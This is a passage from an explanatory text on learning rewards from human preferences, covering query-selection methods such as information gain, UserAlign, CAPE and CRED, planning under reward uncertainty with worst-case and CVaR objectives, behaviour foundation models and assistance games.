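Kang's condition requires this average to stay above zero for every error that would change which responses the agent picks as best. In other words, the users' weights must together cover every direction of the reward that affects a decision. Kang proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient for the fastest learning. When it holds, an agent that simply acts on its current best estimate loses only a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. An agent learning from a fixed dataset needs a number of choices that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. When the condition fails, the total loss keeps growing at least logarithmically for every method in a broad class.

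For example, suppose two users have weights on brevity and formality of (1, 0) and (2, 0). If the agent's formality score is wrong by 1, g is (0, 1) and the average is 0, so no amount of data from these users can reveal the mistake. Adding a third user with weights (0, 1) raises the average to a third, and that user's choices will reveal the mistake.

The faulty formality score doesn't harm the two original users, because neither cares about formality. A newcomer who does care would get bad responses, and would have only a dozen answers with which to correct both the score and the weight on it. Kang's theorem doesn't cover this newcomer, because it applies to a fixed set of users who all supply data. It also assumes that each user's best response beats every alternative by some minimum margin, but people often find several responses about equally good. A company could begin to correct the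 score before the newcomer arrives by collecting training data from a few users who care about formality. By the same calculation, adding ten thousand users who care only about brevity would leave the average at zero.

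## Choosing which questions to ask

An agent may get only a dozen answers from a new user, however much it knows about earlier ones, so it matters which questions it asks. After its principal has picked route 1 twice, the delivery robot would learn almost nothing by offering the same two routes again, but a lot by asking about lava. Researchers call choosing questions this way *active learning*. Mindermann and colleagues used it to question reward designers, and it works in much the same way when an agent asks a user to compare trajectories or responses.

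Planning the best sequence of questions takes far too much computation, because the plan has to cover every combination of answers. Most methods are therefore *greedy*. They pick the best next question, update the agent's belief with the answer, and repeat. They differ mainly in how they score a question.

### Volume removal

*Volume removal* favours the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. When the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the products add up to less than 1 before it rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume removed. For a question with K options, the expected shortfall is

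V = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where p₁ is the agent's overall probability that the principal will pick option 1, averaged over the candidates. V is largest when all the options are equally likely, which gives 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 for two options. The method therefore looks for questions whose answers the agent can't predict.

An answer can be unpredictable because the options are equally good. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that offering the same trajectory K times maximises V. Every candidate reward gives each identical option a probability of 1/K, so the agent's overall probabilities are also 1/K, and these values maximise V. But the agent learns nothing from the answer, because it was equally likely under every candidate.

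Nearly identical options cause the same trouble. If a household robot's user could prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the user would like 4.9 or 5.1. This splits the range in half, but no user could tell the two speeds apart. Volume removal had still worked quite well in earlier research. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search software usually finds a question that is only locally best, which may be more informative than volume removal's true optimum.

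### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed using *information gain* instead, which is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the reward:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate) over the candidates

H is entropy, measured in bits. For a question with two options, it is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about how the principal will answer. The second is the principal's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be to someone who knew the true reward.

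In a toss-up, the agent and the principal each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the gain is 0. If half the candidate reward functions predict one answer with certainty and the other half predict the other, the agent still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but the principal knows the answer, so the gain is 1 bit. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5.

The delivery robot's questions fall between these extremes. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to candidate A (penalises neither grass nor lava), 0.25 to B₀ (penalises grass) and 0.25 to B₁₀ (penalises both grass and lava).

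| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Route 1 or route 2 (grass) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Clean route or short cut across lava | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| A question that splits the candidates cleanly | 0.50 | 1 |

Volume removal ranks the lava question last, below a question that offers two identical routes. Information gain ranks it above the grass question, because a principal who minds lava would almost never take the shortcut by mistake. After the principal chooses route 1 twice, the gain from asking about grass again falls to 0.04 bits, while the gain from asking about lava rises to 0.72 bits.

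This rise also explains why greedy questioning has no general guarantee. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed to have proved that greedy information gain comes close to the best possible sequence of questions, but they withdrew the claim in their 2020 paper on combining demonstrations with comparisons. The usual proof requires that answering one question never makes another more useful, but the lava question can become more useful after another question is answered.

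### When to stop asking

Because each question takes up some of the principal's time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. They proved that asking a series of questions wouldn't be worthwhile at that point either, because on average a question provides no more information after other questions than it would by itself.

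The proof covers only lists of questions that the robot fixes in advance. Suppose each of the delivery robot's questions costs 0.54 bits. The grass question would gain 0.47 bits and the lava question 0.53, so under the rule the robot asks nothing. But it could ask about grass first, then ask about lava only if the principal picks route 1. The principal picks route 1 half the time, and that answer raises the gain from the lava question to 0.70 bits. The plan's expected gain is 0.82 bits and its expected cost is 0.81, so it is just worthwhile. The loss from following the rule here is tiny, so the rule is still a sensible approximation.

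In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues assigned a lower cost to questions in which one feature differed much more than the others, since these should be easier to interpret. They set the overall level of the cost with 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 more. The robot stopped asking close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. With real users, a designer would have to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time, which is hard to judge.

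### Are the questions easier for people?

The researchers compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, including driving on a highway and tossing an object into a basket. They drew 100 random reward functions for each task and had a program answer the questions with realistic errors. Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, whereas volume removal led to more wrong answers than random questions did.

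They also tried adding "About Equal" as a third answer. Under the choice model they used, two identical options would get this answer 46% of the time, so asking about identical options no longer maximises volume removal. Adding the third answer made volume removal perform much better, but information gain still did better.

Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task they got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. For driving and tossing, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart in those questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from them. The participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand, which probably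 made their answers more consistent than usual.

Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't learned something it has. For example, a robot that already knows its owner dislikes grass might still ask a question about grass that seems obvious, because the other feature in the question is new.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

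A demonstration rules out many rewards at once, and a comparison can then resolve a specific uncertainty. In 2020, Bıyık and colleagues simulated users who gave zero, one or three demonstrations before answering comparison questions. With one demonstration and 10 questions, the robot learned the reward as well as it did with 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing game and 20 in a robot-arm task.

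More demonstrations didn't always help. In the robot-arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, but still faster than with none. Good demonstrations are harder to give for this task, and several poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the answers to its questions then had to correct.

The researchers also argued that demonstrations should always come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen one can choose better questions. The argument holds if the robot asks only one question. For several questions, the researchers assume that greedy choices made after a demonstration teach the robot at least as much as greedy choices made without it, which greedy methods don't guarantee. In simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only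 slightly better.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. They used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. People preferred the second system and thought the robot did the task better with it. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, and their demonstrations often led the first system to put too much weight on avoiding the block. In a test with the block closer, the robot trained by that system didn't try to reach the goal.

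People didn't find the second system easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. But questions can reveal preferences that even perfect demonstrations would miss. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drove.

### UserAlign: finding one good response

Information gain treats every bit about the reward as equally valuable, even if it makes no difference to what the agent will do. An assistant that only has to choose one of 20 drafts can ignore any uncertainty that doesn't affect which draft is best. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, built a method called UserAlign for this problem. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model with linear weights and works as follows:

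1. The user makes a request, such as asking what to cook for dinner. A language model writes 20 suggestions, or an image model produces 40 images. Half are ordinary samples, and half come from prompts that make the model think of different interests a user might have.
2. A pretrained network turns each suggestion into 64 numbers, or each image into 512. These serve as the features, so the user's taste is a vector of 64 or 512 weights.
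3. UserAlign finds the weights that best fit the user's answers so far. It also keeps a *confidence region*, which contains all the weights that fit nearly as well.
4. It picks the response that scores highest under the best-fitting weights. As a challenger, it picks the response that could beat the first by the most under any weights in the region.
5. If the challenger's possible lead is below a threshold ε, UserAlign returns the first response. Otherwise it asks the user to choose between the two, updates the region and repeats from step 3.

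The challenger is the response that could beat the assistant's current choice by the largest margin. If the region contains the true weights, no response in the pool can beat the chosen one by more than ε when the questions stop. Pădurean and colleagues set the region so that this holds with at least 95% probability.

A region this cautious is very large. It contains all weights whose loss, the negative log-probability of the user's answers, is within some margin of the lowest. With 64 features and the paper's settings, the margin after 199 comparisons is about 1,060. No allowed weights can have a loss above about 607, so the region still contains all of them. In simulations with ε = 0, this version always reached the researchers' limit of 199 questions.

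### The gamble on noise-free answers

UserAlign therefore assumes that the user never makes mistakes. Each answer then rules out all weights that favour the other response, as in the geometric picture of the feasible set. If the answers contradict each other and no weights remain, UserAlign uses the best-fitting weights. No challenger can beat the top response under those weights, so UserAlign stops asking questions unless the number of questions is fixed.

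This is risky because a wrong answer permanently eliminates the true weights. If each answer has a 12% chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only 28% of the time. A mistake usually won't show up as a contradiction, since 64 weights can fit almost any ten answers. However, mistakes are most likely when the user likes both responses about equally, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short task.

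The gamble worked when a language model simulated the users. For food suggestions, with ε = 0, UserAlign's final pick beat the default response 99% of the time after an average of 19 questions. The cautious version reached 85% after 199. But simple elimination also takes 19 questions to find the best of 20 suggestions. For 40 images, UserAlign needed 49 questions on average, whereas elimination would need 39. UserAlign saves questions by stopping early. With ε = 0.5, 11 questions were enough for its food suggestion to beat the default every time.

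The researchers then recruited 960 people on Mechanical Turk. Half followed their own tastes, and the others played a character described to them. Each person answered a fixed number of questions about food suggestions or images. The questions were chosen either by UserAlign or at random. Participants then compared the resulting pick with the default response, without knowing which method had produced the pick. The table gives the results for people who followed their own tastes.

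| Task | Questions answered | UserAlign's pick preferred | Pick from random pairs preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

People preferred a randomly chosen response to the default only 44% of the time for food and 42% for images, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. With 120 people in each group, each percentage in the table has a standard error of three to four points, so UserAlign's advantages for food after 5 questions and for images are within the margin of error. Its nine-point advantage for food after 10 questions is more convincing but not conclusive. UserAlign's lead was larger among people who played a character, at 11 points for food after 10 questions and 8.5 for images after 20. A character gives people a clearer rule to follow than their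 own tastes do, which suits a method that assumes people answer without error.

Sessions averaged about seven and a half minutes, which is a long time for one dinner suggestion, and UserAlign starts again with each new request. The user could also have read all 20 suggestions, since each was about a sentence long. UserAlign would be more useful with a pool too large to read. In a simulation with 1,000 suggestions, its pick beat the default 91% of the time after 10 questions, compared with 76% when the pairs were chosen at random.

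### Asking a new user about several preferences at once

UserAlign learns about each user from scratch. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines questions with a prior learned from other users, much like the priors in reward factorisation. Its method, CAPE, asks about preferences directly. It may ask, for example, how much a user wants a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. CAPE has learned from complete profiles of earlier users how preferences go together, so each answer changes its predictions about the user's other preferences. If a user rejects a conversational tone, the next question might be about formal definitions. Another language model then writes a response to fit the predicted profile.

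The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. Each problem had 20 to 30 possible preferences, and a simulated user cared about only two to four of them. They scored a generic response at 0% and a response based on the user's full profile at 100%.

| Method | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions | 5 | 68.5% |
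| Average preferences of earlier users | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

The trained language model did worse than asking no questions. On the math problems, it had learned to ask every user the same questions regardless of their answers. Its only training signal was a score for the final response, which didn't show which questions had helped. CAPE learned from the individual preferences in each profile and needed only about 12,000 parameters, compared with the language model's 8 billion.

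Asking five questions raised CAPE's score only about five points above what the averages of earlier users achieved. Little of that gain came from choosing the questions well, since five adaptive questions were about as good as six random ones. Without the learned connections between preferences, the score stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. All the users were simulated and answered consistently, so CAPE might do worse with people who are unsure what they want.

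### Designing the situation as well as the options

A question can reveal a feature's weight only if its options differ in that feature, and in a fixed environment the robot may have no such options to offer. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the robot design imaginary environments and ask about behaviour in those. Earlier work by He and Dragan used a similar idea to help reward designers, but CRED's questions are simple comparisons that any user can answer.

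CRED searches over environments and, within each one, over pairs of trajectories. For a given environment, it draws many candidate weights from the robot's current belief and keeps a few that differ widely. It plans the best trajectory for each, then finds the pair with the greatest information gain. Each option is therefore one that some plausible principal would want, so the robot doesn't waste a question on two bad routes. The outer search changes the environment, for instance by turning a stretch of grass into gravel, to find the one whose best pair is most informative.

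In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task. One task was to carry a cup across a table without passing over electronics, and the other was to deliver food while avoiding asphalt roads. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward correlated with the intended one.

| Method | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
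| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the robot's current best guess, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All the differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. People also found CRED's questions easier. However, the researchers had told the participants which preferences to express, because they needed a known reward to compare with the learned one. People who have to work out what they want may give less consistent answers, especially about places that don't exist.

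CRED also takes more computation than choosing from a fixed set of trajectories, because the robot has to plan several trajectories for every environment it considers.

### Skipping questions that earlier choices have answered

A user's past choices may already settle a comparison that the agent is unsure about. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that detects such cases by having a separate language model rate each response for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality.

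Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and clarity. A user chose a response that was 2 points more accurate and 1 point less clear than the alternative. Another time, the user chose the clearer of two equally accurate responses. We can write these choices as the directions (2, −1) and (0, 1). Adding them together in any positive amounts gives a *preference cone*, the set of changes that the user should regard as improvements. If one new response is 4 points more accurate and 1 point less clear than another, the difference is (4, −1), which is twice the first direction plus the second, so the agent can drop the worse response without asking. A difference of (1, −1) isn't in the cone, and neither is its reverse, so past choices don't settle whether the user would accept that trade.

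The method drops the responses that the cone shows to be worse, then asks about the pair with the strongest unresolved trade-off. It trains the language model itself on the answers, so it needs far more of them than a single user would normally give.

With the same number of questions, the method beat the best alternative by roughly one percentage point on three standard tests of language models. For one model, the win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 56.0%, compared with 55.1% for the best alternative. Another language model simulated the user and also wrote the scoring guidelines for the five dimensions, which probably made the dimensions fit its preferences unusually well. With three other models as the user, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

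### What questions can't reveal

All these methods choose questions using features they have already been given. Suppose the delivery robot has no feature for noise, and two routes are the same length but one passes under a bedroom window. The robot treats the routes as identical and calculates that asking the principal to choose between them would gain 0 bits, so it never asks. If the noisy route also crosses grass, the robot may ask, but a principal who avoids that route because of the noise will seem to dislike grass. More questions about the same routes will make the robot more certain of this false conclusion.

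The newer methods have the same limitation. CAPE asks only about preferences on a prepared list, and Bose and colleagues leave discovering new ones to future work. Zhang and colleagues use five fixed dimensions, so a user's taste for humour would affect their answers without appearing in any of the scores. UserAlign may capture some of that taste in its 64 numbers, but it can only return a response from its pool, even if the user would dislike them all.

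CRED can generate questions about environments other than the current one, but only by varying the features its designers made adjustable. In the delivery task, these were the surfaces of certain roads, so a question could include lava only if lava were one of the listed surfaces.

An assistant could instead ask an open question, such as whether there is anything else it should know. The user might then mention something that no designer had listed, but they may not think of lava either if they have never seen the robot near any. Current models also aren't reliable at this kind of questioning. Bose and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic one.

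A stopping rule does not detect these gaps. Once the robot has learned the weights on time and grass, any question it can construct would yield almost no new information, so it stops asking and starts work even if there is lava on its route.

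## Planning and training with an inferred reward

Once the delivery robot stops asking questions, it needs a rule for choosing a route, because the best route may differ between the candidate rewards in its posterior.

Suppose a shortcut saves 3 units but crosses lava. The posterior assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being no penalty for crossing lava and 0.1 to a penalty of 10 units.

| Route | Return if lava is harmless (0.9) | Return if lava is harmful (0.1) | Average | Worst case |
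|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short cut | 3 | −7 | 2 | −7 |

The short cut has an expected reward of 2 and the clean route has 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the short cut, but one that plans for the worst case takes the clean route.

### Why averaging brings no caution

For a linear reward, the expected return of a trajectory τ is

E[w · φ(τ)] = E[w] · φ(τ)

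The average of the returns equals the return under the average weights, so the robot chooses the route it would choose if it were certain that the average weights were right. In the example, the average penalty for lava is 1 unit, and the robot takes the short cut. It would do the same if it were certain that the penalty was 1 unit, or if it thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the penalty was 1,000 units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans this way discards the uncertainty it computed.

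The same is true of non-linear rewards, because the average of several reward functions is also a reward function. This is no longer true if the robot can learn more before it commits, which is the idea behind the assistance games described below.

### Planning for the worst case

For the Lavaland experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of planning for the worst of a set of sampled weights. The first looks for the worst weights for the whole trajectory:

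choose τ to maximise (minimum over sampled w of w · φ(τ))

The second looks for the worst weights separately at each time step:

choose τ to maximise the sum over its states s of (minimum over sampled w of w · φ(s))

The second version is more cautious. Suppose a route crosses one square of moss and one of gravel, both unfamiliar. One candidate reward function assigns −10 to moss and 0 to gravel, and the other does the reverse. The worst case over the whole trajectory is −10. Taking the worst case at each step gives −20, a total that neither candidate assigns to the route. If a familiar detour has a reward of −15, a robot using the first version crosses the moss and gravel, while one using the second takes the detour.

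The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because each state has one fixed worst-case reward and an ordinary planner can add these up. In the whole-trajectory version, the worst-case weights depend on the rest of the route, so the researchers needed a method based on linear programming instead.

In their preliminary tests, the step-by-step version was much more reliable. They suspected this was because the robot had only a limited sample of weights. Suppose a map contains two unfamiliar hazards, and each sampled weight vector has an independent 10% chance of penalising each one. With 50 samples, there is a 99% chance that at least one sample penalises the first hazard and at least one, possibly different, sample penalises the second, which is all the step-by-step version needs. But there is only a 39% chance that at least one sample penalises both.

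The sample size therefore affects how cautious the robot is. In the short-cut example, there is a 35% chance that none of 10 samples penalises the lava, in which case the robot would drive across it. If the posterior over a weight is a normal distribution, drawing more samples keeps producing worse values, so the robot becomes more timid.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

The table gives the clean route a return of 0 under both candidates. We could equally well have given the short cut 0 under both, which would make the clean route's return −3 if lava is harmless and 7 if it is harmful. The difference between the routes under each candidate would be the same, so the candidates would still represent the same preferences. But the clean route's worst case would be −3, compared with 0 for the short cut, so a robot that maximizes its worst-case return would take the short cut through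 the lava.

Adding a constant to all the returns under one candidate reward function doesn't change which route a robot chooses if it maximises expected reward, since the constant shifts every route's average equally. It can change the choice of a robot that maximises its worst-case return, because it can change which candidate gives a route its lowest return. Choices and demonstrations generally don't determine this constant, so the designer has to fix it by choosing a reference point that is worth the same under every candidate.

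Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- The starting state. The robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.
- The average features of the robot's behaviour in training. The robot tends to repeat what it did there.
- The other available trajectories. The robot subtracts log Z, the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normalising constant, from each return. This favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate.

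The second option worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and usually had a route much like those in training. The researchers expected the best option to depend on the situation.

### What caution costs

Suppose the robot finds an unfamiliar object by the path. With probability 0.9 it is worth 10 units to the principal, and with probability 0.1 it is worthless and carrying it loses 1 unit. Picking it up is worth 8.9 units on average, but the worst case is −1 unit, so the worst-case robot leaves it behind. It would do the same if the object were worth 10,000 units with probability 0.999, because its choice doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is.

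Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this problem, noting that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected to solve it by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. If the robot could find out what the object was before deciding, its reward would average 9. But a strict worst-case robot would never ask if asking reduced its reward at all, because in the worst case the object turns out to be worthless and the robot gains nothing from the answer.

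### Balancing average and worst-case performance

How much caution makes sense depends on the stakes. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a car that detects a strange object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets a strange pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum cleaner has little to lose. Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose a point between the two extremes by maximising

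λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

CVaR, or *conditional value at risk*, is the average return over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. With λ = 1 the agent maximises expected reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst part.

In the lava example, lava has a 10% probability of being harmful, so it is harmful throughout the worst 5% of the distribution, and the CVaR of the short cut is −7. The robot crosses only if 2λ − 7(1 − λ) > 0, which means λ > 0.78. For the unfamiliar object, the CVaR is −1, and the robot picks it up if λ > 0.10. A robot with λ = 0.5 therefore avoids the lava and picks up the object.

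Unlike the strict worst case, CVaR also depends on how likely the bad outcomes are. If the chance that lava is harmful falls to 1%, harmful lava makes up only a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, and the CVaR of the short cut rises to 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 3 = 1. Even a robot with λ = 0 would then cross. Someone therefore has to decide which small probabilities the robot may discount.

In small environments with known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, and can handle thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Brown and colleagues first tested it on the problem of when a factory should replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, while waiting is usually cheap but occasionally very costly. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior over these costs. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in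 the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Values in between slightly reduced the average return but greatly improved returns in the worst 1%.

In the second test, a single demonstration crossed a grid on white squares, which left the penalty for red squares uncertain. The reference point affected the result here. When the agent measured plain return, even its most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red square, because some candidate rewards also penalized white squares, which made a long detour over them risky. The most cautious policy avoided red entirely when the agent measured return relative to the demonstrator's.

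BROIL also beat two earlier methods, but Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. No policy can therefore have a higher CVaR on that posterior than BROIL's at λ = 0, or a higher average than BROIL's at λ = 1. The comparison shows how far the earlier methods fell short on these measures, but not which method would serve a real principal best.

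### The reward-learning training loop

Linear programming is impractical for a robot with continuous movements or a language model. Such agents usually train by trial and error on the learned reward, in a loop:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records what happens.
2. The learned reward function gives a score to each step it recorded.
3. A training algorithm updates the policy, making actions more likely if they led to higher scores than expected.
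4. People compare samples of the new behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers.
5. The agent returns to step 1 with the new policy and reward.

People judge only a small sample of what the agent does, and the learned reward extends their judgements to the rest. This is how a robot arm in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments could learn to close a window from a few dozen answers.

New feedback in step 4 matters because training changes the behaviour that the reward model has to score. Suppose the first comparisons all show a robot moving slowly, and people prefer the faster clips. The reward model learns a positive weight on speed, and the robot speeds up until it is moving faster than in any clip people have seen, where the learned reward is an extrapolation. If people now see clips of the faster robot, they can indicate that it is moving too fast. Without this feedback, the robot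 will keep accelerating for as long as the learned reward rises.

After each change to the reward, the agent also has to rescore any old experience it reuses, since the stored scores came from an earlier version. The designers have to spread a limited number of questions across rounds. Early answers concern behaviour the agent may soon abandon, but if the designers save all their questions for later, the policy has nothing reliable to learn from at the start.

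Most versions of the loop use a single reward, but an agent can also train on a whole posterior over rewards. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) adapted BROIL to do this in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their agent scores each recorded trajectory under every sampled reward and finds the rewards on which its current policy does worst. It then updates the policy to improve average performance, with extra weight on those rewards. This takes more computation than using one reward but no more experience, which is often scarcer. When demonstrations were ambiguous, the method did better than leading imitation methods that rely on a single explanation of them.

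### Behaviour foundation models

Training a new policy for every inferred reward is slow. A *behaviour foundation model* does most of this training before anyone specifies a reward. It learns from records of movement in one environment, such as a simulated robot's random exploration.

The model has three main parts. One turns each state s into a list of numbers, its features φ(s). Another is a family of policies π_z, with one for each *task vector* z. The training algorithm invents task vectors at random and trains each π_z to earn as much as possible of the reward

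r(s) = φ(s) · z

The third part predicts the *successor features* ψ, the discounted total of each feature that a policy will collect from a given state onward. Because the reward is linear, the value of a policy under any weights w is ψ · w. The agent can therefore evaluate a stored policy under a new reward with one multiplication and addition for each feature, without running the policy again.

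When a reward arrives, the agent only has to find the matching task vector. The usual method takes some states with known rewards and uses least squares:

choose z to minimise the sum over labelled states of (r(s) − φ(s) · z)²

It then immediately runs π_z. As with other linear rewards, determining a task vector with 50 components requires at least 50 labelled states.

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024) note in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* that a demonstration can also specify the task. They use a common type of model that computes the task vector as the average of r(s)B(s) over the states in its training data, where r(s) is the reward for state s and B(s) is the model's feature vector for that state. One simple approach is to set r(s) to how often the demonstration visits s, divided by how often the training data does. The task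 vector is then the average of B(s) over the states in the demonstration.

For example, a robot might move along three squares at positions −1, 0 and 1, with position as its only feature. If a demonstrator crosses from left to right and stays on the last square for two more steps, the average position is 0.4, so the robot will go right. If the recording stops as soon as the demonstrator arrives, the average is 0 and the task vector carries no information.

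### Rewards the features can't express

The *span* of the features is the set of rewards that equal a weighted sum of the features. If the true reward is in the span, enough labelled states determine the right task vector, and a perfectly trained model returns an optimal policy for that reward. There is no such guarantee for rewards outside the span.

Suppose the middle square in the three-square example is worth 1 and the others 0. The best-fitting task vector is 0, so the model assigns every square a reward of 0. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) describe this as the extreme case in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. More often, the fit keeps part of the reward and loses the rest. Cetin and colleagues describe a "reward blurring" that makes it hard to specify an exact location.

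But a bad fit doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. If only the right-hand square is worth 1, least squares gives z = 0.5 and predicts rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Two of the three are wrong, yet the robot still goes right, which is the best thing to do. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, proved a bound that covers both situations:

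lost return ≤ (difference in the states the two policies visit) × (largest error in the reward)

The loss compares the optimal policy with the one the model returns. It is zero if the inferred reward is exactly right or if both policies visit the same states equally often.

Cetin and colleagues tried to make the features more expressive. The first part of their task vector roughly describes the task, and the features for the next part depend on it. If the first part places the reward in the top left of a room, later features can describe that corner in detail. The method improved goal-reaching with a simulated robot arm by about 15% in relative terms, but the overall effect was moderate. They concluded that expressiveness was not the main limit in the environments they tested.

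### Finding a better task vector

Sikchi and colleagues asked whether a model already contains better policies than the one least squares finds. Their two methods start from the least-squares task vector and adjust it through practice, leaving the policies unchanged. ReLA trains a small network to estimate the part of the reward that the features don't capture. LoLA tries slightly different task vectors and moves towards those that produce more reward. This search is much smaller than ordinary training, because a task vector has hundreds of components and a policy network has millions. Across 64 simulated tasks, performance rose by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, which showed that the model did already contain better policies. However, LoLA has to restart from states it visited earlier, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible for a real robot.

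Tu and colleagues improved the task vector without any practice. They noticed that least squares fits all the labelled states, so when most have low rewards, its predictions can be badly wrong for the few that matter. Their method, BLS, divides the states into high-reward and low-reward groups and pushes the groups' predicted rewards apart, while keeping them close to the least-squares predictions. They tested it on nine navigation and object-handling tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated tasks that give reward only for success. The table gives averages over five types of model.

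| Method | Practice on the new task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | None | 28.7% |
| ReLA | 20 episodes | 20.8% |
| LoLA | 20 episodes | 27.7% |
| BLS | None | 35.1% |

So the gains from practice did not carry over to these tasks. Perhaps 20 episodes contain too few successes to learn from when the reward is this sparse. BLS also helped on tasks with more frequent rewards, improving performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, though the gains were usually smaller.

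When labels are scarce, a richer set of features can make the task harder to infer. In a maze task, Tu and colleagues increased the number of features from 50 to 500 but kept the same number of labelled states. The success rate of least squares fell from 74% to 9%, while that of BLS fell only from 88% to 80%.

Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the agent collect its own labels. The agent receives a reward after every step and uses the rewards so far to estimate the task vector and a region of plausible alternatives. It then follows the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable task vector in that region. If the policy earns less than predicted, the region shrinks and the agent tries another policy.

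On 12 simulated walking and running tasks, this agent needed five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match a model that had 50,000 labelled states. That is a tenth of the labels, but still far more than a person would want to give. Rupf and colleagues also proved that if the reward is in the span of the d features and the model is perfectly trained, the total loss over n episodes grows roughly like d√n, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero as n grows.

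This optimism is the opposite of worst-case planning, which uses the least favourable weights in the region. An optimistic robot would value the lava short cut at 3 and drive across it to test that value. In a simulator, this results in one bad score. A worst-case planner would be more cautious, but it might never collect the labels it needs.

### Assistance games

A robot can also learn about the reward by watching the principal while they work together. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* describes this as a game between a person and a robot, in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game by the states of the world, the actions open to each player, the effects of those actions, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. The true parameters θ are in Θ, and only the person observes them.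 Researchers now usually call these *assistance games*. The aim is to find a strategy for each player that together maximise

expected total of R(s, a_person, a_robot; θ)

In this setting, a robot that maximises expected reward can behave cautiously. Suppose the delivery robot can wait at the edge of the lava, at a penalty of 0.2 units, until the person shows whether lava is harmful. Waiting gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.2 = 2.5, compared with 2 for crossing at once, so the robot waits. A robot that was sure lava carried a penalty of 1 unit would have no reason to wait. The uncertainty now affects the decision because the robot can act on what it learns.

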